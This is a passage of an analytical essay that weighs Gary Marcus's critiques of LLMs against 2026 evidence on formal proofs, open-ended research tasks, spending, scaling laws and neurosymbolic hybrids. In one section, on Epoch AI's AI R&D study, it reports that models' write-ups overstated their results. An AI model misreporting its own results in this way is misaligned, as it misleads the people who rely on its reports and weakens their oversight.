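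### The part played by Lean and Mathlib

Marcus thinks the most important limit is that Alpöge and Claude relied on resources that medicine and business don't have. He names Lean, which he calls a symbolic "solving system", and Mathlib, which hundreds of people built over several years. Both depend on formal verification, which is much harder outside mathematics. In 2024 he predicted that AI would gain more from verifiable methods in mathematics than in other domains.

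Lean is mainly a proof checker, so calling it a "solving system" overstates its role. It can fill in some routine steps, but it didn't come up with the chain of theta lifts. Mathlib's contribution is easier to see, since it is the only direct dependency of Alpöge's code. Without it, Claude would have had to build up far more of the basic mathematics first.

Marcus can fairly call the system a hybrid of the kind he recommends, but his February post was also about the reasoning of LLMs themselves. In these cases, the LLMs produced the arguments, and Lean only confirmed that they were correct.

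Marcus predicted that AI would progress faster where answers can be verified, and that prediction has held up well. If he is right about the reason, the same models should do much worse on work that software can't check. Several studies from 2026 tested this.

### Research without a checker

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a method for training AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

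Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results can't show how well they would have done without it. This is contamination again, and it will affect any test in which a model has to rediscover something people have published.

A training method can be partly checked by trying it and measuring the gain, but each test costs money, and a good result doesn't guarantee that the method will work at a larger scale. Lean can reject a thousand bad proofs with certainty and at little cost, which makes it practical to give a weak prover the 500 attempts it needs to be reliable. Someone testing new training methods may not be able to afford that many.

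Other research can't be scored until an expert reads it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but they do show that agents can do the technical work without producing acceptable research.

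In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. People graded the answers against the standard Epoch expects from its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

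The average scores also show that the models did much of each task well. An answer that meets four fifths of a demanding standard may be useful to someone who can supply the rest. The tasks come from one organisation, so a different employer might see different results. But a gap of 17 points between two models with similar benchmark scores suggests that benchmarks don't measure something important to this kind of work.

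On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard for a model to check its own work. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are good enough, and it approves 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Of every 1,000 drafts, it would approve 90 good ones and 720 bad ones, so only 11% of the approved drafts would be good, compared with 10% before checking.

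In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They agree with Marcus about where the models are weaker. But they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they don't treat the weakness as a sign that the technology has stalled.

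The gap could have two causes. Models may be worse at reasoning about open-ended questions, perhaps because reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answers. Or their reasoning may be roughly as good in both kinds of work, with mathematics looking better because a checker removes the failures before anyone sees them. The October release partly fits the second explanation, since readers saw the results for 372 problems but not the attempts at the other 3,600 or so, whereas Epoch's graders saw the models' work whether or not it was good.

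To separate the two, researchers could compare unfiltered first attempts in both fields, with experts grading the proofs as well as the reports. If the proofs were still much better, the difference would lie in the models. If not, developers might gain more from building better checks for other kinds of work. Programmers can already run a program against a set of tests, but it can pass every test and still fail on a case nobody thought to include. For most reports, the only check is a person who knows the subject and has time to read closely. If a report takes eight hours to write and six to check properly, a model that drafts it in minutes saves at most two hours.

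## The trillion dollars, scaling and the alternatives Marcus proposes

Marcus had already argued in February 2025 that giving models more time to reason would help mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. In the same essay, he put the industry's spending at half a trillion dollars.

### What the figure includes

In that essay, the half trillion is money already invested in the idea that more data and chips would be enough to reach AGI. Marcus separately lists Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, as "allegedly another half trillion". OpenAI had announced Stargate a month earlier as a plan for the next four years, so adding the two sums would mix money spent with money pledged.

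By late 2025 Marcus was putting the figure at a full trillion dollars, in a post called "A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste". A user named flail shared the post on Hacker News under the title *A trillion dollars (potentially) wasted on gen-AI*, and one reader replied that scaling is almost the only thing that matters in machine learning. In February 2026 Marcus's figure was "close to a trillion", slightly less than before, which suggests that he was using a round number rather than a running total.

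Neither the 2025 essay nor the February 2026 post gives a source or a breakdown for the trillion-dollar figure. A total of this kind could cover chips and data centres, investments in AI companies, and what those companies spend on staff and computing, but these categories overlap. If investors give a start-up $10 billion, the start-up pays it to a cloud company, and the cloud company spends it on chips, adding up all three transactions gives $30 billion. The podcast episode *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, with Marcus as its guest, describes OpenAI as valued at half a trillion dollars, but a valuation is an estimate of what a company is worth, not a sum that anyone has spent.

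Research on reasoning is probably a small part of the total, though Marcus's figure gives no way of measuring it. The same chips can train a model, run an experiment on its reasoning or answer customers' questions. The trillion dollars is therefore a rough measure of the industry's investment in LLMs, but it is little guide to how hard companies have tried to fix the failures in the review. Song and colleagues make no claim about spending.

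### Does the spending show that scaling has failed?

Marcus argues that the industry has spent a vast sum on scaling, the failures are still there, and so the money should go elsewhere. One difficulty is that, by his own figures, about half of the trillion dollars was spent after February 2025. The models named in the review's examples are all older than that, so they can't show what the second half trillion bought. Some of that money may also have gone into data centres that weren't yet running.

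"Failed" is also ambiguous. Marcus's 2025 essay correctly says that pure scaling has not produced AGI. But a method can fall short of AGI and still make models much more reliable, as the falling error rates on the chameleon puzzle and similar puzzles suggest.

Showing that the money was wasted would also require knowing what it could have achieved elsewhere. Marcus has described the choice as another trillion for LLMs or a trillion for hybrid approaches, and says he knows which he would pick. One of his readers would rather spend it on climate science or public health. Nobody can yet compare LLMs with the hybrid alternatives on that basis, because the alternatives have had so little funding. In his essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who writes that money has gone almost entirely to neural networks. Hao is less concerned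 with whether Marcus is right than with the loss of an environment in which researchers could find out.

This is a good argument for funding a wider range of research, but it doesn't show that spending the money on a hybrid would have produced better results. Marcus also has a stake in the answer. An April 2025 post ends with a notice that he is looking for investors in more reliable alternatives. The executives who defend scaling have a much larger stake in the opposite answer.

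### What the scaling laws predict

The case for scaling goes back to a 2020 paper in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that a model's training loss falls smoothly as its developers add parameters, data and computation. In its simplest form, the law for computation is

L = (C₀ / C)^α,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. If α is 0.05, close to the value in the paper, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and another tenfold increase lowers it by 11% again. Each improvement costs ten times as much as the one before, so the law itself predicts diminishing returns for each dollar. Their appearance doesn't mean that the law has stopped working.

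In 2022, Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding, so the loss could keep falling without people getting what they want from AI. He also argued that the scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might not hold forever. Measurements of the loss can test the second argument, but testing the first requires comparing the loss with what models can do.

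Marcus (2025), in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, thought that events had confirmed that scaling was over. Meta had just released Llama 4, and he quoted Andrei Burkov's verdict that "Model and data size scaling are over." Burkov argued that 30 trillion training tokens and 2 trillion parameters hadn't made a non-reasoning model better than smaller reasoning models. Benchmark scores support him about that release. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while OpenAI's o3-mini, released two months earlier, scored 141. But one disappointing release can't show that scaling is exhausted, since Meta may have done it badly.

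### Pretraining stalled, then sped up

Much better evidence came in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model only learns to predict text. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI.

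The measure is the average of −log P over the tokens of a text that the model has not trained on, in this case some of OpenAI's own code. It is also called log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

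Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. This supports Marcus's 2025 claim that scaling was over, since pretraining at OpenAI had nearly stalled when he made it.

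Mowshowitz dates the recovery to GPT-5.3. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, five days before Marcus's post about the review. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as support for his view that pretraining had become boring but had not reached a limit.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation for the sudden change, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research all at once. If this is right, much of the steep fall is catching up and is unlikely to continue at the same rate. It would also count against Marcus's view, because the plateau would be due to one company's difficulties rather than a limit of LLMs.

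The measurements have weaknesses. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can distort the average penalty per token. If the total penalty for a passage is 100, the average is 1.0 when the passage is split into 100 tokens but 1.11 when it is split into 90 longer ones, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. This could hide some of the improvement between the two models.

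Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of time. That missing chart is the most important gap for the argument about money. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, so they can't work out what each improvement cost.

Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. The same Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He describes pretraining loss as an excellent research tool, but it leaves out everything models gain from reinforcement learning.

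### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Those gains have been large. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses; they score 138 and 159 on Epoch AI's index.

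"Scaling" can therefore mean at least three things. A developer can pretrain a larger model on more text, give a model more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or let it write more tokens before it answers. Burkov's verdict covered only the first, the size of models and their training data. The other two also require money and computing power.

The last two are hard to separate because reasoning models brought both at once. GPT-5's scores on the multiplication test of Kreitner and colleagues do separate them for that one task, and show that extra thinking time can help a lot but can also be expensive. Marcus raised the expense in February 2025, warning that customers would be disappointed to pay more and still find errors.

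Epoch AI's index of benchmarks sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Progress was steady on the fourth, WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, but there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

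The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI warns that work with answers that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly, which is what Marcus expected in February 2025.

Precise ratios such as "twice as fast" also depend on the scale. For its mathematics index, one of the four measures, Epoch AI assumes that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

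P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model exactly at the question's level has a 50% chance, one unit more ability raises this to 73%, and a second unit to 88%. Equal steps in ability don't mean equal gains in accuracy, and a different formula would space the models differently.

The cause of the speed-up is also less certain than its existence. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the speed-up began in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, they could be one-off gains from a new method.

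Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the sceptical case in February 2026, using METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. METR sees exponential growth in it. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises ever faster until a turning point and then levels off, and found that the turning point had already passed. The two curves look much alike until growth slows, so it was hard to tell from the data which was right. On Epoch AI's index, a different measure, the top score rose from 156 to 162 over the next four months, with no sign of levelling off.

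Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had been possible only with more expensive models. A chart of the best scores can therefore mislead readers about how much performance a dollar buys. Someone assessing the trillion dollars would want to see scores at a fixed price as well as the highest scores at any price.

The newest data give some support to Marcus's first objection from 2022. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, but capability indexes showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Whatever the reason, better prediction did not raise scores at a fixed rate, though this falls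 well short of showing that the two are unrelated.

### What researchers expect from the architecture

Song doubts that scale alone will fix every failure, and told Live Science that human-level reasoning may need new architectures, stronger world models, better training for robustness, closer integration with structured reasoning, and interaction with the physical world. Developers could do some of this, such as training for robustness, without giving up LLMs. Song also called the progress of neural networks extraordinary.

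Federico Nanni, a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, goes further. He calls step-by-step prompting "a trick" and thinks transformers can only be pushed so far. He made his remark about their limits "from a philosophy-of-mind point of view", so it is partly a claim about whether a language model could be a mind, which benchmark scores can't settle. His view looks much weaker as a prediction about which problems such systems can solve after the mathematics of autumn 2026.

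Marcus's February post also cites "the big AAAI survey that said that LLMs won't get us to AGI". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025. According to van der Weij, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies.

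Marcus's paraphrase changes this result in three ways. The question was about current AI approaches in general, and LLMs are only one of them. It was also about scaling those approaches up, so someone who expects an improved LLM to reach AGI could also have answered "unlikely". Finally, Marcus replaces "unlikely" with "won't", which rules the possibility out.

The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. In the AAAI (2025) report, 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the result rests on about 150 to 170 answers, with a random error of about seven percentage points either way. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more likely to answer.

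The survey is still good evidence that doubts about pure scaling were common among researchers in early 2025, when reasoning models were about six months old. It also supports Marcus on symbolic methods, since The Decoder reports that 60% of respondents thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning would have to be symbolic.

### How a neurosymbolic system works

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Marcus explained why he wants this combination in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers in training. The networks could copy some even numbers that were not in the training data, but consistently failed on odd ones.

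In binary, every even number ends in 0, so training on even numbers never required the network to produce a 1 in the last place. Given 0111 (seven), a network that had learned "always end in 0" would produce 0110 (six). A symbolic program with the rule "output = input" works for every number, but only because a programmer already knew the rule. Writing down the rules for recognising a cat is much harder. A hybrid is meant to combine the benefits of both approaches.

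AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is a clear example. Its symbolic part starts from the facts in a geometry problem and applies fixed rules to deduce everything that follows. This often isn't enough, because many proofs need an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention. When the symbolic part can't complete a proof, a language model adds a point or line, and the deduction starts again.

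Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The language model might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. The symbolic part can then deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. The suggestion doesn't need to be proved, because a useless point only wastes time.

In its developers' test, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. Its symbolic part solved 14 by itself, and GPT-4 alone solved none. This is strong evidence that a hybrid could beat the LLMs of that time in a field with exact rules. It is less useful as a guide to 2026, when general LLMs were writing research-level proofs in ordinary mathematical language. AlphaGeometry is also limited to geometry.

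### Do LLMs with tools already qualify?

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus applied that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and called it neurosymbolic. Leaked source code had shown that the agent contains a 3,167-line file of conventional program logic, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling". He also counts Code Interpreter, which lets a chatbot run programs, as neurosymbolic, because running code hands part of the work to symbolic AI.

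The leak shows that Anthropic used conventional code, but not how much that code contributes. Nearly every LLM product runs inside ordinary software. One of Marcus's readers pointed out that even GPT-3 came with filters that searched its output for forbidden strings. If any system with some rules around a neural network is neurosymbolic, the term covers almost the whole industry, and its success is not evidence for one approach over another.

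Critics accuse Marcus of retreating from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to the much weaker claim that LLMs need tools. He had already called for keeping deep learning as one tool among several in a 2018 article, which partly answers the charge. But in a February 2026 post he urged Silicon Valley to focus on "alternatives to LLMs", and Claude Code, which has an LLM at its centre, fits his older position better than that advice.

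Hybrid systems differ in which component does most of the reasoning. AlphaGeometry does most of its logical work with explicit rules, which is close to what Marcus proposed in 2012. An LLM that uses a calculator or has its proofs checked in Lean is also a hybrid, but the language model does most of the reasoning.

Researchers could test the claim about Claude Code by running an older and a newer model inside the same software, then running the newer model with a minimal version that only passes commands to the computer. If the newer model did nearly as well with the minimal version, and the older one did badly even with the full version, the improvement would come mainly from the model. If switching to the minimal version hurt performance more than switching to the older model did, Marcus would have a strong case. Epoch AI's finding that progress was slower on a test without tools fits his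 view, but that test also limited the number of attempts.

Marcus told Hoffmann that combining the two kinds of AI might get us "part of the way there", and that a better idea could come tomorrow or take a decade or more. In the April post, he called neurosymbolic AI only the first of four steps he had set out in 2020. He expects the others, which involve knowledge, reasoning and world models, to follow in time, but he gives no dates, so the forecast is hard to disprove.

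Since 2014 he has proposed a more definite test for AI in general, in which a system watches a new film and explains why the characters act as they do or why a line is funny. The film must not be in the training data. If a system passes, the argument about credit will start again unless both sides have agreed in advance which tools it may use.
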